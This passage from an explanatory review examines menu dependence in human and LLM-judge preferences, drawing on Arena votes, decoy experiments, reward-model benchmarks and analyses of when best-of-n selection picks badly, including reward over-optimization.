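| Relation | Example | k, votes from 2023–24 | k, votes from 2025 |
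|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 of March and June 2023 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.23 (0.97 to 2.37) |
| Sizes of one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.45) |
| Generations from one developer | Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.34) |

Votes between related chatbots are therefore more lopsided than the chatbots' scores imply, and the gap is largest for the most closely related ones. The 2025 collection has about a thirteenth as many votes, too few to determine each multiplier separately, but its results are in the same direction.

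One explanation is that two versions of a chatbot share most of their habits, so voters compare them on the few points where they differ. In a random utility model, the random parts of their appeal are then correlated, which leaves less noise in the comparison. If unrelated chatbots have no such correlation, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between versions. The 2025 votes support this explanation, because similar wording predicted decisive votes and family relationships added little to the prediction. In the older votes, family relationships still mattered after controlling for similarity. In both collections, similarity of wording or formatting was a better predictor than similarity of meaning.

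The size of the effect for versions depends on how one treats ties, which made up 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated chatbots. Including every tie lowers the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.21. Timing matters less. Arena shows new chatbots unusually often, but the multiplier is still 1.36 when each chatbot gets a separate score for every week.

The leaderboard hardly changes when Bakshi and colleagues correct for these effects, since about 89% of votes are between unrelated chatbots. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one, because the ordinary scores imply odds between related chatbots that are about 9% too close to even.

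### A test with three answers

Arena voters see only two answers at a time, so their votes can test whether log-odds add along a chain but not the rest of Luce's axiom. Lopsided votes between near-copies could have different causes, with different consequences for larger menus. If the appeal of two versions rises and falls together, adding the second version should take votes mostly from the first, as the nested logit predicts. But voters might also read more carefully when two answers look alike, which could make the votes lopsided without any similarity effect in a menu of three.

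Bakshi and colleagues therefore used four language models, each from a different developer, as judges of menus of three answers. The answers came from eight inexpensive models, which had responded to 200 prompts drawn at random from Arena. These eight included two pairs that differed in version and two pairs that differed in size. The judges saw the prompt and the anonymous answers, and replied with the letter of the best one.

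One menu might hold answers from Llama 3.1 70B, its successor Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini. In the comparison menu, an answer from an unrelated model such as Qwen3 32B replaces the one from Llama 3.3. The test measures how far the swap moves the odds between the other two:

δ = (log-odds of GPT-4o mini over Llama 3.1, with Llama 3.3 on the menu)
− (the same log-odds, with Qwen3 on the menu).

δ is zero if Luce's axiom holds. It is positive if Llama 3.3 takes its votes mostly from Llama 3.1, and negative if adding Llama 3.3 makes Llama 3.1 more popular, as in an attraction effect.

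Language models often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers rotated the order until each answer had appeared once in every position. Even with rotation, a judge that sometimes picks a position regardless of content gives every answer some extra votes, which moves the odds between two answers closer to even. This effect is larger when the third answer is very good, because the other two then get few votes based on their content. The researchers therefore took the unrelated answer from the model whose strength in pairwise choices was closest to that of the near-copy it replaced.

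With this control, δ was positive for all four judges and averaged +0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). Each judge was tested on 16 combinations of related and unrelated models, and δ was positive in 51 of the 64 results. The average δ was also +0.10 when the unrelated model was chosen at random instead of by strength. A shift of 0.10 turns an even split between two answers into 52.5 to 47.5, so it changes their order only when they are almost tied.

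### Many prompts or one?

These results pool choices over 200 prompts, and pooling can produce a shift even if Luce's axiom holds on every prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for stories, and suppose both Llama models have a Luce strength of 3 on code and 1 on stories, GPT-4o mini has 1 on code and 3 on stories, and Qwen3 has 2 on both. The table shows the resulting shares of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini.

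| Third answer | Code | Stories | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 43% and 14% | 20% and 60% | 31% and 37% |
| Qwen3 | 50% and 17% | 17% and 50% | 33% and 33% |

The odds of Llama 3.1 to GPT-4o mini are 3:1 on code and 1:3 on stories, regardless of the third answer. When the choices are pooled, however, adding Llama 3.3 puts GPT-4o mini ahead of Llama 3.1, a shift of 0.17. This happens because Llama 3.3 wins most of its votes on code, where Llama 3.1 would otherwise have won most of its own. Differences between prompts produce the effect here, as differences between people did in the vaccine example.

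The real models showed this pattern too. A model's success on a prompt correlated at 0.35 with the success of another version of the same model, and at 0.09 with that of an unrelated model. When Bakshi and colleagues compared the odds separately for each prompt and then combined the results, the average shift fell to +0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09.

| Judge | Shift pooled over prompts | Shift within prompts |
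|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | +0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.13 (0.06 to 0.21) | +0.12 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.08 (−0.03 to 0.16) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.08) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.07 (−0.04 to 0.18) | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.06) |
| Average | +0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |

The last column matters more for best-of-n, which always selects among answers to one prompt. Two of the four judges showed a clear similarity effect there. When the related answers came from a larger and a smaller model of the same generation, Claude Haiku 5.5's votes shifted from the outsider to the larger model's answer. This could be an attraction effect if the smaller model's answer resembled a worse version of the larger model's, but that is only a guess because the researchers did not design any answer to be a decoy.

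In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models rank three answers to prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection with several AI-written answers to each prompt. The models ranked the answers again after a fourth had replaced the third, and the researchers counted how often the two remaining answers switched order.

| Judge | Order of the first two reversed, swapped answer listed last | Order reversed, swapped answer listed first |
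|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Menu dependence would be a substantial problem for these judges if it caused all of these reversals, but Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often the judges reversed the order when they ranked the same three answers twice. They also did not check whether the swapped answers resembled either of the other two, so the reversals cannot be attributed to a similarity or an attraction effect.

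### Evidence from people

The closest human evidence on larger menus comes from PRISM, the dataset that was the source of the question about South Africa's president. Participants saw up to four short answers to their own prompt on one screen and rated each from 1 to 100. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 7,990 of these menus and treated the top-rated answer in each as the person's choice.

Ratings of answers on the same menu were more strongly correlated when the models were related. After adjustment for each model's average, the correlation was 0.50 for two versions of the same model, 0.27 for two sizes of the same model and 0.14 for unrelated models. The evidence for an effect on choices was weaker. Having another version of a model on the menu shifted the odds towards unrelated models by 0.17, but the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.39. For another size of the model, the estimate was −0.03.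 The only clear shift was for Claude 2.0 and 2.1, at 0.40 with an interval from 0.08 to 0.69.

Correlated ratings alone could explain the result for versions. A simple model with normally distributed ratings and the measured correlations predicted a shift of 0.20, without assuming that anyone's opinion of an answer changes with the menu. The observed shift was 0.22, excluding menus with a tie for the top rating.

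The researchers also warn that results about chatbots may not carry over to single answers. An Arena score describes a chatbot's performance across all prompts, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. A single score per chatbot may fail partly because it combines prompts, which a reward model doesn't do. But two answers that one chatbot writes to the same prompt are often very similar, and developers commonly train reward models on such pairs. Votes between them might therefore also be more decisive than the Bradley–Terry model allows.

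Bakshi and colleagues looked for this in 177,467 comparisons in which trained labellers chose the better of two summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. When both summaries came from the same model, k was 1.17, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.24, but separate analyses of the two parts of the data gave only 1.02 and 1.08. Votes were also less decisive when two model-written summaries were closer in meaning, the opposite of the Arena pattern. The researchers call the test inconclusive.

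### A decision model with added options

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* reports a larger and cleaner test, though it did not test choices among answers to prompts. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Most of the texts were short user requests, such as messages to a bank, and the options were labels for what the user wanted.

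For each text, they compared the odds of the correct label against the strongest wrong label before and after adding a third option. They analysed only texts on which each of these labels had at least a 5% chance. The table shows the average shift in log-odds towards the correct label.

| Added option | Shift when listed last | Shift when listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Label similar to the wrong one | +0.10 | +0.18 |
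| Label similar to the correct one | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Random label | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Unrelated topic | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | +0.36 | +0.57 |

A label similar to the wrong one hurt the wrong one, which is a similarity effect. An attraction effect would have moved the odds the other way, and the interval of 0.07 to 0.12 around the first figure rules that out on average. In the second row, a label similar to the correct one made no detectable difference when it came last, but helped the correct one when it came first, as an attraction effect would. The paper gives no interval for that figure. Its authors also chose the added labels for their similarity and did not build decoys that only one of the original labels dominated, a test they leave for future work.

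The paraphrase of the wrong label works like "feline" in the pet example. IIA predicts that adding it would cut the correct label's average probability from 66% to about 49%, but that probability fell only to 64%. The paraphrase took most of its 12% from the original wording. Jev therefore nearly treated the two wordings as one option, although exact substitutes would have split the wrong label's share equally.

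Longer lists shifted the odds more. After allowing for random variation between calls, the typical shift in either direction was about 0.26 with four options. With sixteen, it was 0.42 if the added labels came from the same subject area and 0.53 if they did not. Accuracy was still about 85% with sixteen options, so large shifts in the odds did not make the final choices less accurate on average.

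Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed nearly all the menu dependence. But picking the option with the highest chance of "yes" gave the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the list.

### Decoys for language models

Experiments with planted decoys have mostly given language models the kind of options that psychologists give people. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters. In one example, the first nurse had three years of experience in one skill and six in another, and the second nurse had the reverse. The decoy had one year less than the first nurse, the target, in each skill, but the second nurse was better than the decoy in only one. Adding such decoys raised the target's share of choices for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and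 for five of six with GPT-4. The effect remained when the instructions warned against it.

Valkanova and Yordanov also tried other positions for the third candidate and found signs of a compromise effect in GPT-4. It chose the target more often when the third candidate had very uneven experience, which made the target the most balanced of the three. In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) report similarity, attraction, repulsion and compromise effects in several GPT models, with some differences from the human pattern.

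A decoy can have opposite effects even on models from the same developer. In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025), adding a decoy raised the share of option A from 15% to 38% with GPT-4o, but lowered it from 34% to 14% with GPT-4o mini. The models almost never chose the decoy itself. Option B remained the most common choice for both models, so neither change was a reversal.

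Regularity can be violated even when the options are not numbers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about how important family is in life. Without "not at all important" among the options, a model might answer "very important" 75% of the time and "not very important" 15%. With that option included, the figures might be 84% and 7%. Adding an answer that the model hardly ever chooses would therefore make "very important" more likely.

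The studies of planted decoys described so far all tested older models. Newer models may behave differently, but it would be unwise to assume they are immune. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) found that using a larger model or having it reason in writing did not reliably reduce the influence of a shopping scenario on choices between two products, although the experiment varied the scenario rather than the menu.

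### Medical articles with a decoy

In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) used longer texts and tested people as well as language models. They asked 540 people and nine models to rate the credibility of web articles about three COVID-19 treatments from 1 to 5. The target was an article with false information but plausible details. In one condition, it appeared with a more obviously false decoy on a similar subtopic. In the other, an ordinary article replaced the decoy.

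People's average ratings of the target hardly changed with the decoy. On the question about certain blood pressure drugs, for instance, the average was 3.95 without the decoy and 3.98 with it. When Liu and He looked only at people who had opened the decoy before the target, the average on that question rose to 4.44, but ratings on the other two questions did not change significantly. People chose what to open, so those who read the decoy first may have differed from the rest.

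The models' results depended on whether they had access to their ratings from earlier searches. With this history, GPT-4o rated the target significantly higher on all three topics, for example 3.51 instead of 3.02 on the blood pressure drugs. Without it, the rise was significant on only one topic.

The study's six GPT and Llama models give 18 combinations of model and topic. With the history of earlier ratings, the target's rating rose significantly in ten and fell significantly in two. Without it, the rating rose in four and fell in six. GPT-3.5 rated the target lower on every topic when the decoy was present, which looks like a repulsion effect. A judge choosing among answers usually has no such history, so the mixed results without it are more relevant.

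These significance tests also treat 45 runs of the same prompt as separate observations, so they show that the ratings differed for these particular articles but provide little evidence about other texts. A higher rating also doesn't necessarily change which article a model would choose. Liu and He report that in the conditions with decoys, the models still gave the correct articles the highest ratings on average.

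### How many people would a test need?

No published experiment appears to have included a decoy among three or more AI-written answers and asked people to choose. PRISM offered menus of that size, but its answers came from randomly chosen chatbots. The people who judged medical articles rated them one at a time and never had to pick one.

The number of people such a test needs depends on the size of the effect. If three answers each get about a third of N independent choices, the estimated log-odds between two of them have a variance of 3/N + 3/N = 6/N. Comparing two menus doubles this to 12/N. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% threshold, the shift has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. A shift of 0.10, like the pooled one among the language-model judges, therefore requires

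N = 2.8² × 12 / 0.10² ≈ 9,400

choices from each menu, or about 18,800 in total. Detecting the within-prompt shift of 0.03 would take about 105,000 per menu.

An attraction effect as large as the average in the original beer study would be much easier to detect. It would turn an even split into about 59% to 39%, with 2% choosing the decoy. By a similar calculation, detecting it would take about 380 choices per menu.

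These figures assume that every choice is independent. Several choices by one person, or on one prompt, contain less information than the same number from different people on different prompts. In the test by Bakshi and colleagues, the judges made 38,400 choices from menus with near-copies, but all on the same 200 prompts, and the interval around the pooled result is about as wide as 15,000 independent choices would give. A study with people would also need to use both menus for every prompt to distinguish a shift within prompts from one that arises only when the prompts are pooled.

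## When best-of-n picks badly, is menu dependence the cause?

The studies that most directly measured best-of-n's failures checked each pick against scores or labels that were fixed for each answer. Menu dependence in people's choices cannot explain those failures, because the scores and labels did not change with the menu. Menu dependence could still cause other bad picks that such studies would miss.

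The table lists the main explanations and what each would look like in data.

| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Ranking errors add up over many rivals | The scorer ranks the best answer above most rivals, but not above all of them |
| Coarse scores produce ties | Several answers share the top score, and the pick depends on how ties are broken |
| Scores track the prompt more than the answer | The correlation with reference ratings falls after subtracting each prompt's average |
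| A larger search finds the reward model's errors | As n grows, the reward model's score keeps rising, while quality by an independent measure stops rising or falls |
| Menu dependence | People prefer the returned answer to the menu favourite when they see only those two, but not when they see the whole menu |

### Errors add up over many rivals

In the earlier example, a scorer that ranks the best answer above each rival 95% of the time, with independent errors, ranks it above all 15 rivals only 46% of the time. With 3 rivals the figure is 86%, and with 63 it is 4%.

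Real errors are correlated, because all fifteen comparisons use the same score for the best answer. If the scorer underrates that answer, several rivals may overtake it at once. This concentrates the errors on fewer prompts, so the scorer picks the best answer more often than it would if they were independent. Suppose the fifteen rivals are equally good, and each answer's score is its true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise lowers accuracy on each pair to 95%, the scorer picks the best answer 70% of the time.

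Other patterns of error give very different results. The scorer finds the best answer 95% of the time if all the errors fall on the same 5% of prompts, but only 25% of the time if no two errors fall on the same prompt, because 75% of prompts then contain one. Pairwise accuracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of how often best-of-n will succeed.

The benchmark *RMGAP* uses the same answers in its pairs and its menus of four. The best model that outputs a single number ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly and picked the right answer from 49.2% of menus. If its errors in comparing the right answer with each of the other three were independent, the menu figure would be 0.70³, or 34%. The model with normal noise, adjusted to 70% accuracy on pairs, gives 47%. Ordinary noise in the scores is therefore enough to explain the drop from pairs to menus.

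Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *RMB*, a benchmark with separate sets of pairs and longer lists. They had GPT-4 rate each answer on a five-point scale and used the ratings to decide which answers should win. Each list has one winner and at least two losers, and a reward model passes a list only if it ranks the winner above every loser.

| Model | What it judged | Pairs correct | Lists correct |
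|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | helpfulness | 81.5% | 63.9% |
| Starling-RM-34B | helpfulness | 77.4% | 60.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | harmlessness | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| Mistral Large | harmlessness | 72.5% | 58.3% |

The drop from pairs to lists cannot come from menu dependence, because none of the models was given a whole list. Starling-RM-34B scores one answer at a time, and the other three models are chatbots that compared the winner with one loser at a time. Mistral Large did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on pairs but better on lists, which could happen if its errors were concentrated in fewer lists. The pairs and lists are different test items, though, so some of the difference may come from the items.

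Most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses menus of one correct and three incorrect answers. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. The change of format should account for part of this drop, since random guessing gets 25% of menus right but 50% of pairs. But the prompts are also new and harder, so the drop does not isolate the effect of the format.

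Its labels don't depend on the menu either. One set of prompts includes rules such as answering without the letter "u", and a program checks whether each answer follows the rule, regardless of the other answers on the menu. The highest-scoring model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, was right on only 66.3% of these prompts.

### A good correlation can hide weak selection

Developers often test a language model as a judge by correlating its scores with reference ratings. Landesberg (2026) shows in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that this test can mislead. For each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, GPT-5 scored four answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Three answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of them with different instructions, and the fourth from a larger Llama model. Each answer already had a reference score.

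The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. To measure how useful they were for selection, Landesberg calculated what share of the possible gain the judge achieved:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best answers − average quality of random picks).

Recovery was only 21%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick when there is a single best answer.

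The correlation looked better than the selection because differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's. A judge could give 80 to every answer to an easy question and 40 to every answer to a hard one. If answers to easy questions really are better, its scores would correlate well with quality, but they couldn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27.

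Scores that track the prompt make a weak selector look like a good one. They don't cause bad picks by themselves, since adding the same amount to every score on a menu leaves the order unchanged. Tracking the prompt doesn't inflate pairwise accuracy, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

Easy comparisons can also inflate the results. Landesberg had a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Including it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, though the judge was no better at choosing among the four serious answers.

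The same problem appeared in a pilot closer to usual best-of-n, with one model writing all four answers to each prompt. GPT-4.1 mini was the judge, and scores from the stronger GPT-5.2 served as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the recovery figure is very uncertain.

### Ties at the top

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100, but it used only about twenty different values. It gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score 99% of the time.

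A tie matters only if the tied answers differ in quality, so a tie among near-copies of equal quality does no harm. In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, best-of-n picks at random and gets an average quality of 0.74.

Sampling more answers does not solve the problem. Suppose a judge gives full marks to a quarter of all answers. Out of sixteen answers, about four get full marks, and best-of-n returns one of them at random. Out of sixty-four, about sixteen do, and the average quality of the pick is almost the same.

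*RMGAP* reports an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rating answers one at a time, got 43.8% of pairs and 20.0% of menus right, both below chance. The likely reason is that the benchmark counts ties as errors. The same model got 66.8% of pairs and 43.8% of menus right when the researchers used it as a verifier, which is another way to get scores from a language model.

A finer scale can reduce ties without making a judge more accurate. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that marked each checklist item true or false with judges that rated each item from 0 to 10. In reinforcement learning, the ratings produced fewer tied answers in all eight settings. Models trained on the ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, but the ratings were not consistently more accurate.

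Ties are mainly a problem for language models that give scores as text. Standard reward models have much less trouble with them because they output numbers with many decimal places.

### Asking the judge to compare

Landesberg also asked GPT-5 to compare answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 almost always chose an answer and was right 78.5% of the time.

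Each answer's reference score was the same in both tests, so its quality did not depend on the answer it was compared with. The result is therefore not evidence that answers have to be judged in context. Comparing the answers revealed differences that the judge's separate scores had missed. The 7,000 pairs also included 500 with an unhelpful answer, which made the overall figures higher than they would be for similar answers.

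Averaging five separate scores for each answer was much less useful. On 500 prompts, it reduced the share with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking ties is therefore not enough to improve selection much if the extra precision is mostly noise.

Direct comparison did not help in a stricter test with four answers per prompt. The judge compared all six pairs, and the answer that did best in those comparisons was selected.

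| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with separate scores | Recovery with all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Recovery fell for both judges, even though the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was almost four times its result in the main study, so these figures may not apply more widely. But they show that a benefit on pairs does not always carry over to a menu, which matters for joint scoring too.

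### A larger search finds more errors

A reward model can rank nearly all pairs correctly and still select badly if it greatly overrates a few rare answers. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers have a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all the others. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by at most about 2 points. But best-of-n returns a flawed answer whenever the n samples include at least one, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

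| n | Chance of returning a flawed answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

Researchers call this reward over-optimization or reward hacking. The best-known early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They optimized against one reward model and used a second, in place of human judges, to measure quality cheaply at many levels of optimization. As they optimized harder, the first model's score kept rising, but the second model's score eventually fell. Both models gave each answer a fixed score, so the decline did not require menu dependence.

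Sriraman and Block prove a bound on how much this can hurt. They compare best-of-n with a better language model, the target, by how often each one's answers beat a fresh answer from the original model. Let ε be the chance that the reward model and the true ranking disagree about two random answers, with a tie in only one of them counting as half a disagreement. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall in win rate is at most

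n × ε × log(1/ε) + E(n / log(1/ε)).

The first term grows with n because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as it was in a single sample. If the reward model is wrong about a rare kind of answer, selection can multiply the damage by n, as in the example.

The second term measures how much of the target's output best-of-n may fail to find. E(M) is the sum, over all answers, of any amount by which the target's probability exceeds M times the original model's. Suppose the target gives 30% of its probability to one excellent answer that the original model writes 1% of the time. If no other answer exceeds the limit, E(10) is 30% − 10 × 1%, or 20%, and E(30) is zero. This term falls as n grows, so a developer has to choose an n large enough to find good answers but small enough to avoid finding many errors.

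Measured by win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee possible for any method that only samples and scores answers. An earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues found best-of-n suboptimal, but it measured the average true reward of the picks. A few answers with extreme rewards can change that average a lot but have little effect on the win rate, because an answer can do no worse than lose a comparison.

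Sriraman and Block also propose a simple way to stop the damage from growing with n. The system picks at random from the top 1/M of the answers instead of returning the top one. With 64 answers and M = 16, for example, it picks one of the top four. The error term then depends on M instead of n, so sampling more answers no longer makes the guarantee worse.

Over-optimization and menu dependence can both make a reward model trained on pairs look worse on larger menus. Researchers can distinguish them by showing people just two answers, the one best-of-n returned and the one they preferred on the full menu. If people still reject the returned answer, the reward model was wrong about that pair. If they now prefer it, the reward model was right about the pair and the larger menu changed their preference.

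### What swapped labels do to selection

Training data can contain errors that are hard to notice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. On 200 trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report the switch 91% of the time, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

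The result suggests that many annotators have only weak preferences between answers, or do not remember them well. It does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because the switch came after people had chosen, and an ordinary annotation system would have recorded the original choice.

To test how unreliable labels affect reward models, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in part of a public dataset and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. For the smaller of two reward models, accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at about 16% swapped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

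A smaller gap does not by itself harm best-of-n. If 70% of people prefer A to B, randomly swapping 10% of the labels reduces A's recorded share to 66%, and swapping 30% reduces it to 58%. A stays ahead until half the labels are swapped, so with unlimited data, random swaps below that level would compress the scores without changing their order. The noise does change the order when data is limited. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model ranked about 11% of test pairs in the opposite order from the same model trained on the original labels, and with 30% swapped, about 20%.

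Wu then used the reward models to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of best-of-n shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, but it disappeared only at 50%, where pairwise accuracy had also fallen to chance. At lower shares, the experiment supports the weaker conclusion that selection can get worse while pairwise accuracy still looks acceptable.

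Every reward model scored its picks higher as n rose, including the one trained on 50% swapped labels. The highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of 4, even when the numbers are meaningless. A developer therefore cannot treat a rising score as evidence that the picks are improving.

Swaps did more damage when they affected close comparisons. When Wu swapped only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, about twice as many as when the same number of pairs were swapped at random. This matters because people are probably least sure of their choices when two answers are close. But the experiment did not vary the menu and again measured quality with a pointwise scorer, so none of the damage came from menu dependence.

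### When is pairwise accuracy enough?

If a reward model puts every pair of answers in the right order, no other reward model can do better at best-of-n. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this. The reward model puts any n answers to a prompt in the same order as the true reward does, so the answer with the highest score also has the highest true reward. No selector can do better on any set of answers the language model might produce, so none can do better on average.

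The result is specific to best-of-n. Razin and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can improve a language model very slowly, even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if the scores for likely answers are too close together. In their experiments, training with such a reward model raised the true reward more slowly than training with reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the language model's own answers correctly. Best-of-n does not have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

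The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the prompt and the answer. With menu dependence, there may be no such reward. In the earlier example, A wins both of its pairwise votes but B is the menu favourite. If the true reward follows the pairwise votes, best-of-n with an accurate reward model returns A, which is optimal by that standard. If the true reward follows the menu choices, B should come first, and a reward model that correctly predicts the vote between A and B counts as inaccurate.

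If we instead let the true reward depend on the menu too, a pointwise scorer could not match a reward that ranks the same answers differently in different menus. Perfect accuracy on pairs would then no longer guarantee the best pick from three answers.

The proof also doesn't cover reward models that are very accurate but not perfect. The reward model that overrated 1% of answers could rank 98% of random pairs correctly and still pick a flawed answer from 64 samples almost half the time.

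### A comparison that would isolate a menu effect

To measure how much menu dependence contributes to bad picks, researchers would need people to judge the same answers in pairs and on a full menu. The answers have to be the same because reward models often do worse on unfamiliar data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, found large drops in accuracy when reward models trained on one preference dataset were tested on another.

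For a menu of four answers, the researchers would randomly assign people either to choose from all four or to judge one of the six pairs. They would then split the people who saw the full menu in half and use the first half's choices to identify the menu favourite. They would use the second half's choices to measure the popularity of three picks: the reward model's choice, the answer that wins the pairwise votes, and the menu favourite.

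Suppose that, averaged over many prompts, 24% of the second half choose the reward model's pick, 33% choose the pairwise winner and 35% choose the menu favourite. The reward model's pick then trails the menu favourite by 11 points. Nine of those points come from the model's failure to predict people's pairwise votes, and better training on pairs could recover up to nine. That training could not recover the other two, which come from the difference between pairs and menus.

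The second half is necessary because, if two answers are equally good, one will usually get more votes in the first half by luck. Measuring its popularity with the same votes would exaggerate the menu favourite's lead and could show a menu effect where none exists. The researchers would also need enough votes on both pairs and menus to identify the winners reliably. Otherwise the format with fewer votes would look worse because its winners were less certain. On prompts where the pairwise votes form a cycle, they could use the answer with the highest average vote share.

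A gap between the pairwise winner and the menu favourite can come from differing tastes alone, as in the vaccine example. To check whether it does, some people would have to judge both the pair and the full menu, in random order and far enough apart that they are less likely to remember their first choice. Some people will change their answers just because they are inconsistent, so a second group should judge the same pair twice to show how often that happens.

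When a menu is too large for people to judge every pair, researchers could ask them to compare only the reward model's pick with the menu favourite. For sixteen answers, that means judging one pair instead of 120. If the menu favourite wins, the reward model made an ordinary ranking error. If the reward model's pick wins, the preference between the two has reversed from the full menu. About 200 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 majority in that pair at the usual 5% threshold. Researchers would still need fresh votes from the full menu to confirm that the menu favourite leads there.

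## Should best-of-n copy choices from a menu the user never sees?

Suppose an experiment of this kind finds that people prefer A to B when they see only those two answers, but B is their favourite when they see all sixteen. The votes alone cannot show which one best-of-n should return, because the user will see only one of the sixteen answers.

### The case for ignoring the menu

A shopper can see a decoy on the shelf, but a best-of-n user never sees the rejected candidates, which are random samples that the system discards. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40 in a pair, but B overtakes A whenever the menu also includes a flawed near-copy of B. If each sample has a 5% chance of being such a near-copy, a set of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 64 has a 96% chance. A selector that copied menu choices would then often return A from small sets and nearly always return B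 from large ones. The user would have no reason to want this switch, since the question and the two answers would be the same.

A pointwise scorer cannot make this mistake. It is also harder to manipulate, because if several companies' models supply the candidates, a company cannot promote its own answer by also submitting a worse version of it.

This argument treats the rest of the menu as a distraction. The economist Amartya Sen gave reasons why it sometimes isn't.

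### Sen's polite guest and cautious diner

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In one of Sen's examples, a person always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, the person takes the small one, but takes the medium one if there is also a large slice. The order of small and medium has reversed, but both choices make sense once we know that it is rude to take the biggest slice.

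One reply is that "the medium slice, when it is the biggest" and "the medium slice, when a bigger one is left for someone else" are different options, so the guest never reversed a preference between the same two things. This makes the guest's choices consistent, but only by adding facts about the menu to the description of each option. For a chatbot answer, it would mean distinguishing "answer A, when the system discarded C" from "answer A, when there was no C". A user who never learns about C has no reason to care about that distinction.

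Politeness also constrains the person who chooses. In a 1997 example, Sen imagines a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host offered the most comfortable chair but would not rush to take it. In best-of-n, the system is like the host. Giving the user the best answer deprives nobody else of it, so politeness gives the system no reason to pass over that answer.

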